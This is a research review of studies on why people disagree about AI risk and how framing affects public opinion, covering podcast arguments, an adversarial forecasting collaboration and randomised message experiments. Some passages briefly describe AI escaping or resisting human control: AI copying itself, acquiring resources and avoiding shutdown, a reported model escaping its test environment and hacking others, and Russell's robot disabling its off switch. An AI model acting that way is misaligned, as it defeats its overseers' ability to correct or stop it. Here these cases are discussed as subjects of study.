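A questionnaire can show which conclusions people tend to hold together, but not how they reach them. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) studied guests' reasoning about AI in nearly 500 episodes of the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, a series of long interviews, many of them with AI researchers and executives.

Two language models, DeepSeek and Claude, separately summarised what each guest had said about the effects of AI, listed the guest's conclusions, and broke the supporting argument into premises. They also added unstated premises that the argument needed. GPT-4.1 then compared the two versions and produced a final one. The models labelled every conclusion as optimistic, neutral or pessimistic, and sorted the premises into five types.

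To find out where guests disagreed, Koçak and colleagues paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones on the same topic. The models judged whether the conclusions in each pair contradicted each other, meaning that one person could not hold both. Someone could believe both that "AI will create more jobs than it destroys" and that "many workers will end up in worse jobs," so those two conclusions are compatible. On existential risk, 82% of the opposed pairs contradicted each other, compared with 37% on jobs and 26% on human relationships. Much of the apparent dispute about AI companions, for example, is between people making different points.

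For each contradictory pair, the models then searched for premises that could not both be true. They marked a clash between premises as a root if settling the other clashes would not remove it. The table shows the results for existential risk. The figures for definitions are the remainder after subtracting the other four types.

| Type of premise | Example | Share of premises | Share of root clashes |
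|---|---|---|---|
| Causal claim | Making AI more useful also makes it more controllable | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | Superintelligence will emerge gradually | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Fact | Formal checks of software never reach 100% certainty | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value | Human extinction is unacceptable | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definition | Permanent control of AI counts as a "perpetual safety machine" | about 5.5% | about 4.1% |

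Causes and forecasts made up two thirds of the root clashes but only about 39% of the premises. Values came up less often in the clashes than in the arguments. Forecasts were even more prominent in the dispute about jobs, where they made up 47.8% of the root clashes. Values seemed to matter more in the dispute about relationships. Eugenia Kuyda, founder of the AI companion company Replika, pointed to measured reductions in loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not deny those, but thought a machine was a poor substitute for contact with people. However, the dispute about relationships had too few conclusions to rule out chance.

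### LeCun against Yampolskiy

One pair is LeCun and Yampolskiy. LeCun argues that superintelligence will arrive gradually. He expects engineers to first build systems as smart as a cat and add safeguards as they go, much as they made jet engines safe through decades of refinement. He also expects many companies to have powerful AI, so good systems can be used against rogue ones. In his view, new technologies have always led to countermeasures, so catastrophic risks are manageable.

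Yampolskiy argues that nobody can guarantee the permanent safety of superintelligence, and he compares permanent control of it to a perpetual motion machine. In his view, engineers would have to write the most complex software ever made and keep it free of bugs for a century or more, even though AI systems will eventually modify themselves and meet people with bad intentions. They would also have no second chance, because the risk is existential.

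According to Koçak and colleagues, the two disagree at seven points. Three of these are root disagreements: whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether good AI systems could undo the damage done by rogue ones, and whether the history of countermeasures applies to a disaster that nobody survives. In the models, the other four, including whether anyone can guarantee that safeguards will work, follow from the disagreement about gradual progress.

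That last step is doubtful, because even if progress were slow, Yampolskiy could still argue that checks on software never reach certainty. Two of the three roots are also hard to tell apart. LeCun's claims about good AI systems and about countermeasures both conflict with the premise that there is no second chance, yet the models classified one conflict as causal and the other as factual. The exact percentages for each type therefore depend partly on how the models divided and labelled the arguments.

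The two conclusions may not contradict each other. A risk can be manageable even if no one can guarantee safety, as in aviation. Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm one failure would do. If a technology has a 0.1% chance of failing each year, the chance of at least one failure in a century is about 10% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰). An airline can accept that for an engine part, but if the first failure kills everyone, the same reliability means a 10% risk of extinction over the century.

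LeCun also repeats the claim that AI will lack humans' evolved drive to dominate. None of the seven disagreements involves this claim, because Yampolskiy's argument doesn't depend on AI wanting to dominate anyone. In the whole debate on existential risk, the models found only six chains of reasoning based on the idea that AI lacks dangerous drives because it is designed rather than evolved. They found ten that relied on the claim that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence.

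### What podcast arguments leave out

The evidence comes from a single podcast, whose host chose the guests and the questions. It also depends on language models to fill in what people left unsaid, including 42.5% of the value premises. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation. But they compared the arguments with summaries written by language models, and they did not check the later steps, which used the models to identify contradictions and explain them.

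Counting pairs gives sweeping statements a lot of weight. The models compared each of the 87 optimistic conclusions on existential risk with nearly all 106 pessimistic ones, so a guest who flatly denied the risk could add about a hundred contradictions. Koçak and colleagues accounted for this repetition when estimating their margins of error and still found an excess of causal and forecast contradictions.

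Values may play a larger role in disagreements about pace than in disagreements about risk. Almost everyone thinks extinction would be terrible, so people have little reason to argue about values when they debate how likely it is. But two people who agree on a 5% risk of extinction could disagree about whether faster cures for disease would justify taking it.

Koçak and colleagues say that theories that trace disagreement to culture and values would not have predicted their results. A supporter of the cultural theory of risk could answer that values influence which causal claims people find believable. For example, an individualist who dislikes regulation may sincerely conclude that markets will keep AI safe, and would then argue only in terms of causes and forecasts. The podcast study shows where the stated arguments differ, but not why each person finds one side convincing.

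### Two months of debate

Experts might agree if they argued properly with one another. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes one attempt at this, an adversarial collaboration held in April and May 2023. In an adversarial collaboration, people with opposing views work together to find out exactly where they disagree and what evidence would change their minds.

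The researchers recruited 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two subject experts) and 11 people concerned about AI, mostly safety researchers and others who knew AI well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of the concerned participants. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They debated on an online forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side and had to summarise that person's views during it.

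The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either human extinction or a collapse in which the population stays below one million, or the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

| Estimated probability of catastrophe by 2100 | Median at start | Median at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
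| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

The concerned group moved by five percentage points and the sceptics by 0.02. The sceptics look far more stubborn partly because the changes are measured in percentage points. In odds, the concerned median fell by a quarter, from 1:3 to 1:4, while the sceptics' median rose by about a fifth. An argument strong enough to double the odds would move someone from 25% to 40%, but would move someone at 0.1% only to 0.2%.

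Even these small changes owed little to the debate. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because politicians and the public had responded more to AI since the release of GPT-4 that March. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered theirs, not counting one who corrected a typing error. The study had no comparison group of people who followed the news without debating, so it can't precisely separate the effects of the news from those of the debate.

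Misunderstanding explains little of the failure to agree. By the end, both sides could list most of the other side's best arguments. The sceptics did miss one argument from the concerned participants, that many things have to go right for humanity to survive. It mirrors the sceptics' own argument that many things have to go wrong for humanity to die out. If extinction requires six independent steps, each with a 50% chance, the risk is about 1.6%. If survival requires six independent precautions to work, each with a 90% chance, the risk is about 47%. Both calculations are correct, and the choice between them depends on whether one sees survival or extinction as the normal result of building superintelligence.

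### What would change their minds?

The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would bring the two sides closer together. The best candidate was a finding that AI outside the laboratory can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The finding would come from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or from a similar group.

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with two participants, given the aliases Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael put it at 22.9%. If testers found these abilities by 2030, Blake's estimate would rise to 0.22% and Yael's to 30.5%, widening the gap to about 30 percentage points. If they didn't, Yael's would fall to 19.4%, narrowing the gap to about 19 points. Their combined estimate of the chance of such a finding was about 22%, so waiting until 2030 would narrow their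 disagreement by only about one point on average.

Sceptics about AI risk cannot expect to be persuaded, because if they did, they would already be worried. A person's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can therefore see at most a 10% chance of learning something that raises their estimate to 1%. This holds for any well-informed sceptic, however open-minded.

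The two sides also differed about whose opinions count as evidence. Concerned participants said they would become much less worried if at least three of five named safety researchers halved their estimates. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered this question said they would not change their own estimates at all.

Participants disagreed about what the same economic news would imply about AI risk. Ten said that growth of more than 15% in the world economy in a single year before 2070 would raise their estimate of the risk, eight said it would lower it, and four said it would make no difference. Some thought such growth would show that AI had become dangerously powerful, while others thought it would show that humans had learned to control it.

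### A model of AI or an outlook on society?

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the sceptics and the concerned participants have different worldviews. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned participants trusted such arguments more, and started from the observation that when a more intelligent species such as humans arrives, it has often wiped out less intelligent ones. These are beliefs about history and evidence, not preferences for hierarchy. A person can also think that humans drove mammoths to extinction without thinking that life among humans is a ruthless competition.

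The forecasts for particular outcomes by 2100 suggest that the main disagreement is about AI itself:

| Outcome by 2100 | Concerned median | Sceptical median |
|---|---|---|
| AI intentionally causes human extinction | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI unintentionally causes human extinction | 3% | 0.01% |
| Humans use AI to cause extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| Human misuse of AI causes a large drop in well-being | 2% | 4% |
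| Powerful AI exists but is not widely used | 4% | 20.4% |
| Nobody develops powerful AI | 12% | 10% |

The two groups' medians differ by a factor of 600 for extinction that AI causes on purpose, but only by a factor of about 17 for extinction that humans cause with AI. For a large drop in well-being through misuse, the sceptics gave the higher estimate. If a rosier view of human nature explained why they were less worried, all their estimates for misuse should have been lower. With 11 people in each group, a difference between 2% and 4% means little, but the differences for extinction by AI are far too large to dismiss.

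The sceptics differed in how they expected AI to develop. Some expected it to remain a tool and compared its effects to those of the internet. Others expected AI to act on its own goals, but thought that humans or other AI systems would keep it in check, or that it would share human values. Many also expected a long delay before AI became dominant. Both the sceptics and the concerned group gave about a 90% chance that AI would surpass humans at more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

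In all three studies, then, "worldview" mostly means a model of what AI is and how well humans can control it, together with general habits of weighing evidence, rather than a social outlook on dominance. This conclusion is provisional because none of the researchers measured social dominance orientation, competitive-world belief or zero-sum belief. Personality could also play a part. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* notes that sceptics met deadlines more often and spent more time on each question. It also notes that some early readers guessed the concerned group was more open to new experiences, though the participants were not given a personality test.

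An expert's social outlook might still influence which technical claims they find plausible, or it might matter more for their views on pace than on risk. When Field asked participants what was wrong with the text they had read, one complained about American restrictions on AI while "the enemy nations" were already overtaking the United States. None of Field's nine statements covers this worry about control through AI. Adding scales for social dominance orientation and zero-sum belief to the same survey would show whether these attitudes predict when experts want AGI, after accounting for their views on the off switch.

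## Experiments that change how AI's harms and benefits are described

Experimenters can test whether fear of AI makes people want its development slowed, which surveys can't show. They give randomly chosen people an alarming or reassuring text about AI, then ask everyone the same questions. If fear does have this effect, an alarming text should increase both readers' fear and their support for slowing AI. It might also make them care less about dangers the text leaves out.

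### Is worry a limited pool?

Some critics argue that warnings about human extinction distract people from the harms AI already causes. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editors of *Nature*, who in 2023 urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

The psychological theory that people have a limited capacity for worry would explain such a distraction, since worrying more about one danger would leave less worry for others. The psychologist Elke Weber has used this theory to explain why people become less concerned about climate change during an economic crisis. A LessWrong post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, argues the opposite, that worries about AI usually go together. For example, someone who reads that engineers may lose control of a superintelligence might also start to doubt that they can keep bias out of hiring software.

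To find out whether people have a limited pool of worry, researchers have to raise one worry and see what happens to the rest. A correlation isn't enough. In the Clearer Thinking survey, people who worried about one harm from AI tended to worry about the others too, but that would also happen if everyone had a limited pool and some people's pools were larger.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments, with 10,800 participants in total, that varied how AI's harms and benefits were described. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Each group read five headlines with their opening lines, about either catastrophe, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or benefits, except for a comparison group that read none. ChatGPT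 had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the responses.

The table shows how the catastrophe headlines changed people's ratings, compared with no headlines.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause catastrophe | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
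| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI can cause present harms | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The adjusted p-values account for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, so even if the headlines had no effect, chance would produce three or four significant results at the 5% threshold.

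The headlines made people more convinced that AI could cause a catastrophe, but did not consistently lower their concern about present harms. Six of the seven estimated effects on concern about present harms are positive, whereas they should be negative if people have a limited pool of concern.

The exception is the drop of 0.42 in the perceived impact of present harms in the second experiment, which was just short of statistical significance after adjustment. If the second and third experiments measured this about equally precisely, their average effect is −0.16, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.36 to +0.05, so a small distraction effect is still possible. Such an effect could arise because misinformation looks less serious to someone who has just read about extinction, and not because people had used up their capacity for worry.

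Even after reading about catastrophe, people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than a catastrophe, and more likely to do so. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* quotes Gilardi as saying that people are "much more worried" about present risks. That fits their ratings of capability and likelihood, but they rated the impact of a catastrophe about the same as that of present harms, so ratings of impact evidently don't depend on the number of lives at stake.

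The experiments leave much of the critics' argument untested. Participants could rate every danger highly, but parliaments have limited time, newspapers have limited front-page space, and a foundation can't spend the same million dollars on both preventing extinction and checking hiring software for bias. The critics could therefore be right about politics and funding even if they are wrong about individual worry. Reading five headlines once is also very different from following years of news coverage.

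Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants whether they would support AI regulation or sign a petition for responsible AI development, but their article reports only the ratings of risks and benefits. It therefore shows that catastrophe headlines change how people perceive AI's risks, but not whether the headlines change what people want done about those risks.

### Support for further development

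An American experiment from May 2024 came closer to measuring how fast people want AI to develop. All 3,036 participants read a one-sentence definition of AI. Of these, 829 then read a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's benefits, 877 read one of similar length on its harms, and the other 1,330 read nothing more. The two articles covered the same subjects, including jobs, health care, public safety and schools. For example, participants given the benefits article read that AI could tailor lessons to each pupil, while those given the harms article read that pupils might no longer learn to write.

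| Agreement or support, from 1 to 7 | Benefits article | Harms article |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive impact on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Support for the further development of AI | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Importance of federal regulation | not significant | +0.21 |
| Scientists should understand all future problems before releasing more AI applications | not significant | +0.31 |

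The harms article changed both beliefs and policy preferences. It lowered support for further development by 0.67 points, which is about 0.38 standard deviations, using a standard deviation of about 1.8 points estimated from the p-values. The average reader of the harms article was less supportive than about 65% of the comparison group, a large effect for one short text.

There are two reasons to treat this figure with caution. The published text gives the same pair of numbers, +0.24 and −0.67, for a separate question about whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks, so one of the pairs may be a copying error. The researchers also removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, a rule that could not apply to the comparison group, which had no article to read. Each article group ended up more than a third smaller than the comparison group. If the groups started out equal in size,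 the rule removed many inattentive people from the article groups but not from the comparison group. Comparing the two article groups with each other avoids most of this problem, and they differed by 0.91 points.

The question was whether people support AI's further development, not how fast it should go, so someone who supports it might still prefer half the current speed. The statement about understanding all problems before release is closer to a call for a pause, and only the harms article increased agreement with it.

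The harms article reduced support for development about three times as much as it raised support for regulation. This fits the survey by O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, in which people who expected more benefit from AI supported its use much more but had about the same views on how to govern it.

Shorter texts seem to have much less effect. In an earlier American experiment, 58% of people supported AI development when they read no message about it, 59% when they read a sentence about AI making people safer and solving problems, and 55% when they read that it "could spell the end of humanity". The sentences came with pictures. The harms article's effect of 0.38 standard deviations would correspond to about 15 percentage points on a question that splits people evenly, compared with three points for the single sentence about the end of humanity. The longer article gave people more reasons, but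 the attention rule could account for some of the difference.

Tone can affect risk perception and policy preferences differently. Another experiment, with 1,200 Americans, compared fearful and hopeful appeals about existential risk from AI. The fearful appeal raised perceived risk the most and had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause. The hopeful appeal raised perceived risk less but increased support for regulation more, partly because it convinced people that regulation could work. People who are frightened but think regulation is useless have little reason to support it, though they may still want a pause.

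### AI and the environment

Some alarming texts about AI concern its electricity use rather than catastrophe or lost jobs. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read one of four short texts or none. Some participants read that AI could reduce energy use in buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by 40% if combined with efficiency policies and cleaner power. Others read that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland does. Each message came in two versions, one citing a scientist and the other a news article.

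Participants answered on scales from −100 to +100. The table combines the two versions of each text.

| Outcome | Average without a text | Energy-saving text | Energy-use text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on the environment | 8.5 | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Stricter environmental rules for AI companies | 41.7 | −4.2 (not significant) | +5.4 |
| Subsidies for AI-enabled heating and cooling | – | +15.4 | −6.3 |
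| AI's effect on humanity | – | +1.8 (not significant) | −10.5 |
| Future use of chatbots | – | −0.6 (not significant) | −9.3 |

Brodeur and colleagues report in their abstract that positive messages lowered support for regulation, but this result was not significant (p = 0.069), even in a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction and so halves the p-value. The p-value for the negative message would rise from 0.027 to 0.054 in an ordinary two-sided test. One-sided tests are legitimate here because the researchers preregistered their predictions, but neither result is strong.

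The two effects on regulation are nearly the same size, so the fact that only the negative message's effect reached significance doesn't show that only that message works. The clearest comparison is between readers of the two texts, whose support for regulation differed by 9.7 points. If the five groups were equally large, that difference is about four standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The texts did affect support for regulation, though how much each contributed is uncertain.

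For subsidies, the positive text had more than twice the effect of the negative one, and the negative text's effect was statistically significant only after adjusting for participants' characteristics. Brodeur and colleagues point out that the positive text was about energy efficiency in buildings, like the proposed subsidies, while the negative text was mostly about chatbots and internet searches. The same mismatch may explain why only the negative text made people expect to use chatbots less. A fairer comparison would need a negative text about heating systems or a positive one about chatbots.

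Beliefs about AI's environmental impact changed about five times as much as support for regulation. Participants who rated the view each text expressed of that impact gave averages above +70 for the positive text and below −70 for the negative one, so misunderstanding of the texts doesn't explain the gap. Many people may already have wanted stricter rules, or may think AI uses too much electricity but prefer to build more power stations.

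None of this directly measures how fast people want AI to develop. Environmental rules might delay new data centres, but a person could want both strict rules and very fast development powered by clean energy.

Whether the text cited a scientist or a news article made almost no difference. Messages about scientific consensus may matter more. In two preregistered experiments, *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) found that such messages increased support for socially beneficial AI. The number of technology leaders mentioned also seemed to matter in the 2023 pause polls.

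### Messages that people find moving

Campaign groups often test which messages will win support by asking people to judge them. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious ran "dial tests", in which participants turn a dial to show their reactions as they listen. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends a story that begins with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, continues with the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked others, and ends with future catastrophe. It reports that this story worked with conservative and liberal men and women.

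People can find a message compelling without changing their opinions, for example because it expresses what they already believe. Suppose 70% of people support strict AI rules. A message about jobs might raise support to 72% and one about extinction to 76%, yet most people could still call the jobs message more compelling because it is closer to their own lives.

The same problem affects a larger test by Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a project of the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. They wanted to find the messages most likely to make people act, for example by signing a petition. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and showed them to 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four random messages each time, and so saw each message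 about three times.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children and then weapons of mass destruction. Inequality and mental health did worse, and existential risk came last. The Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete* calls existential risk the worst theme "across all demographics", but in Trippenbach and colleagues' own breakdown it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

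This method measures only the relative appeal of the 18 messages, not whether any of them made people more likely to act. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk messages are ineffective, but showing this would require a comparison group that saw no message. Three messages are also a small sample of what someone could write on a theme. The average for mental health was low mainly because of one message about a person whose AI therapist made them doubt what was real. Without that message, the average would have been about zero.

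Although messages about jobs succeed, they may not lead to political action. In the project's focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but often thought they were responsible for retraining or protecting their own position. Someone moved by a message about unemployment could respond by taking a programming course.

Trippenbach and colleagues also argue for avoiding talk of extinction because reminders of death make people defensive, people underestimate exponential growth, and an AI takeover is too remote from personal experience. They acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI. The experiments with randomised messages count against the strongest version of the argument, since catastrophe headlines made people more convinced that AI could cause a catastrophe, and appeals to fear raised support for a pause. But none of those experiments measured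 whether people later joined a campaign, so Trippenbach and colleagues may still be right about mobilisation.

### Explaining AI as data processing

The FrameWorks Institute, a communications think tank, wants people to think less about AI taking over and more about bias and the power of those who develop AI. Its report *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends describing AI as a computer process that finds patterns in data and is not conscious. In interviews and focus groups, people who had argued that AI could take over seemed reassured by this description and began to talk about AI as something humans control.

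Those conversations had no comparison group. The description moves people from the agent view towards the tool view, but the reassurance may be misplaced. In Stuart Russell's example, a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to disable its off switch whether or not it is conscious, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off.

The institute also ran three randomised surveys with 7,867 American adults between July 2022 and March 2023, each with a group that read no message. Explaining how people select data, design systems and interpret results reduced by about 4% to 6%, depending on the version, agreement that AI doesn't need humans. Describing AI as an "echo" of society's biases had little effect alone, but adding a mention of powerful interests raised agreement that biased generative AI causes harm by 6.5%.

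These results are less certain than the large total sample suggests, because the FrameWorks Institute divided it among 32 messages and three comparison groups, with about 225 people in each. Comparisons between groups of that size can reliably detect only differences of about 0.26 standard deviations or larger. Testing 32 messages on five sets of questions would also require 160 comparisons, about eight of which would be statistically significant by chance.

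One question in the first survey came close to measuring how fast people want AI to develop. It asked how much they would support halting the use and development of AI by existing companies until an independent ethical assessment was complete. The institute's published charts show changes in beliefs about bias and human involvement, but no effect on that question or on support for regulation. The charts are therefore evidence that an explanation can change how people understand AI, but not that it changes what they want done.

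### Larger changes in belief than in policy

Since the main experiments used different scales, it helps to express each change as a percentage of the full length of its scale.

| Text | Beliefs about AI's effects | Support for regulation | Other policy preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe headlines | 3% to 7% more belief that AI can cause catastrophe | – | – |
| Article on harms | 13% more negative | 4% higher | 11% less support for development |
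| Article on benefits | 7% more positive | Not significant | 4% more support for development |
| Text on AI's energy use | 15% more negative | 3% higher | 3% less support for subsidies |
| Text on energy savings | 10% more positive | 2% lower (not significant) | 8% more support for subsidies |

Beliefs changed several times as much as support for regulation did in the experiments that measured both. Large majorities in polls already support regulation, which leaves fewer people for an alarming text to persuade. Support for further AI development seems easier to change, but that estimate depends mostly on one experiment.

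The negative texts usually had larger effects than the positive ones. People may give more weight to bad news, but the negative texts may also have been more vivid or used stronger facts. A study as small as the reading test among AI experts could easily miss even effects of this size.

None of these experiments shows whether the effects last, and Brodeur and colleagues name this as a question for future research. On other political issues, Dennis Chong and James Druckman found in 2010 that the effect of a message often faded within weeks, so people who heard opposing messages at different times tended to give more weight to the latest one. The effect of a single article about AI could fade in the same way, while repeated news coverage might sustain it.

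### Hearing both sides

Outside an experiment, people who read about AI's harms will usually read about its benefits too. If the effects of the two 400-word articles added up, someone who read both would become 0.43 points less supportive of further development (0.24 − 0.67). In the environmental experiment, adding the effects in the same way gives an increase of only 1.2 points in support for regulation on a 200-point scale (5.4 − 4.2). But the effects may not add up, because a reader can use one article to find fault with the other.

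In an AI Impacts survey, about 570 people estimated the likelihood of an existential catastrophe from AI before and after seeing arguments for the risk. PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly* reports that estimates rose by an average of 1.3% when people saw no counterarguments. When counterarguments appeared alongside the arguments, more people lowered their estimates than raised them. The size of the changes also depended on whether people answered with a text box, a slider or buttons, so the exact figures mean little.

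Some participants may have started with a vague fear of AI and heard the arguments against that fear for the first time. If so, a balanced debate about AI risk could leave the public less worried, even if the arguments for the risk would have raised worry on their own.

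## Experiments on rivalry, autonomy and shared control

A few experiments vary who has power over whom, so they test the theories about dominance more directly than articles about lost jobs or extinction do. Some experimenters told people about an arms race with China, some described an AI that needs no instructions, and others asked people to choose who should make the rules for AI. The samples range from 39 to 14,239 people, so a result of "no effect" is much weaker evidence in some studies than in others.

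### An arms race with China

The best-known experiment on the race frame dates from June 2018, more than four years before the release of ChatGPT. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, report a preregistered survey of 2,000 American adults. All of them read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning, in which the United States and China were investing billions of dollars in AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons and propaganda. A comparison group read nothing more. Everyone else read one of three short news articles:

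- The United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, with a quotation from a senior National Security Council official.
- The arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk.
- The arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

Participants then gave their views on two policies. One was to invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was to work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

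Only the article quoting Musk had a clear effect. It lowered support for military investment, but none of the articles changed support for cooperation. The size of the drop is uncertain. Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter of the same report, gives it as 27%, while Zhang and Dafoe's summary describes it as slight. The 27% may be 0.27 points on a five-point scale of agreement, which would be 0.22 standard deviations if answers had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. With about 500 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect differences of 0.18 standard deviations or more, so an effect of this size would be only slightly above the minimum.

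Hawking's article contained the same warning about war and did not have a significant effect, but the true effects of the two articles could be quite similar.

The comparison group had also read about an arms race, so the experiment measured only the effect of adding a further argument to the race frame, not the effect of the frame itself. The call to stay ahead of China may have added little to what participants had already read. Many participants may also have already believed that China was a strong competitor. The researchers asked each person to rate AI research in either the United States or China. Of those asked about the United States, 46% rated its research above average or the best in the world, compared with 52% of those asked about China.

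Support for investment in military AI was almost unrelated to support for cooperation with China (a correlation of −0.05), perhaps because people who wanted the investment hoped to negotiate from strength. People who had read Musk's warning were more inclined to treat the two policies as alternatives. The Center for the Governance of AI suggests that future messages should explain how military investment could make cooperation less likely.

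### Newer tests of the race frame

In an experiment reported in *US-China Tech Decoupling Increases Willingness to Share Personal Data in China*, Lee, Larsen and Wu (2025) reminded randomly chosen Chinese internet users of either the competition with the United States in AI or American sanctions on Chinese technology companies. The reminders made people more willing to share personal data with private companies and strengthened their belief that data is a key input for Chinese companies competing in AI.

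Men and university graduates responded more strongly, which Lee and colleagues attribute to nationalism. But sex and education are only indirect signs of nationalism, and graduates' stronger response may come from knowing more about how AI companies use data. The experiment still comes close to measuring attitudes toward the pace of AI development, because people accept less privacy to help their country's AI industry. Someone could accept this and still think AI is developing too fast.

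Rivalry can also change how people feel about a particular AI system. *One Schema, Two Verdicts?* (Cheng, 2026) describes a preregistered experiment in which messages about technological threats from abroad made people feel less positive about a foreign AI system. In a further experiment, people judged the same AI model after researchers attributed it to the participants' own nation, a rival power or an international open-source community. Cheng concludes that people judge AI partly by its geopolitical identity. If so, some apparent fear of AI is fear of control through AI, since people react differently to the same technology when its owner changes. The seminar abstract gives no group sizes or effect sizes, so it is unclear how small an effect these experiments could have detected.

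No published experiment seems to have described AI development as a race to one random group and without a rival to another, then asked both how fast AI should develop. Such an experiment would not be difficult, since about 400 people per group would be enough to detect a shift of 0.2 standard deviations in pace preferences. Detecting a shift that is 0.2 standard deviations larger among people high in social dominance orientation (SDO) than among people low in it would take about 1,600 per group. For now, the claim that talk of a race makes the public want faster AI rests on politicians' use of the frame and on polls without a comparison group.

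### Who should control superintelligence?

Two small American experiments dealt with control of superintelligence. In one, 39 participants answered a series of questions about whom they would trust with sole control of it, and most came to conclude that they should trust no single entity. In the other, 40 participants imagined being the US president and had to decide whether to launch a pre-emptive strike against China after a breakthrough in AI. Neither exercise significantly changed attitudes to international cooperation.

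Participants in both experiments already strongly favoured shared control of superintelligent AI. Their average opposition to leaving it in the hands of one country was above 6 on a scale from 1 to 7. Average agreement that a joint international project would be better than a competitive race was between 5.6 and 6.1, and average trust in any single entity to control superintelligence was around 2.

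With about 20 people per group, each experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 standard deviations or more. If the standard deviation was 1.2 points, that is about 1.1 points, and an average of 6.1 cannot rise that much on a scale that ends at 7. The exercises could have persuaded a good number of people without producing a significant result, so the failure to find an effect is almost no evidence about whether such exercises work.

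The high averages may also have little to do with AI. A commenter on the experiments expected people to give a 6 or 7 to the statement that no single country should have sole control over something, whatever the thing was. Researchers could check this by asking some participants about superintelligence and others about the world's wheat supply. If the scores were the same, the statement would measure a dislike of monopolies. The commenter found the support for a joint project a little more surprising, but thought it would depend on the wording. The statement describes the alternative unattractively, as a "competitive race", and leaves out the option of not building superintelligence at all.

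### Ordering a strike on China

Another experiment used a version of the president's scenario in which advisers report that a Chinese AI system has begun to improve itself rapidly, and that China intends to give it control of Chinese systems, including the military, within days or weeks. China appears to be concealing its position to delay a response. No further reliable intelligence will arrive in time, and the national security team unanimously recommends an immediate strike.

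Among the 40 Americans in the second control experiment, 90% of conservatives authorised the strike, compared with 20% of liberals. These percentages come from very few people. If half of the participants faced the decision and were split evenly by ideology, nine of ten conservatives and two of ten liberals authorised it, and one different answer in each group could have changed the figures to 80% and 30%.

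The gap is so wide that chance is still an unlikely explanation. If ideology made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear in fewer than 1% of such samples. But its size is very uncertain, with 95% confidence intervals of about 55% to nearly 100% for conservatives and about 3% to 56% for liberals. The experimenter also did not randomise ideology, so conservatives may have differed from liberals in other relevant ways, such as age or trust in military advisers.

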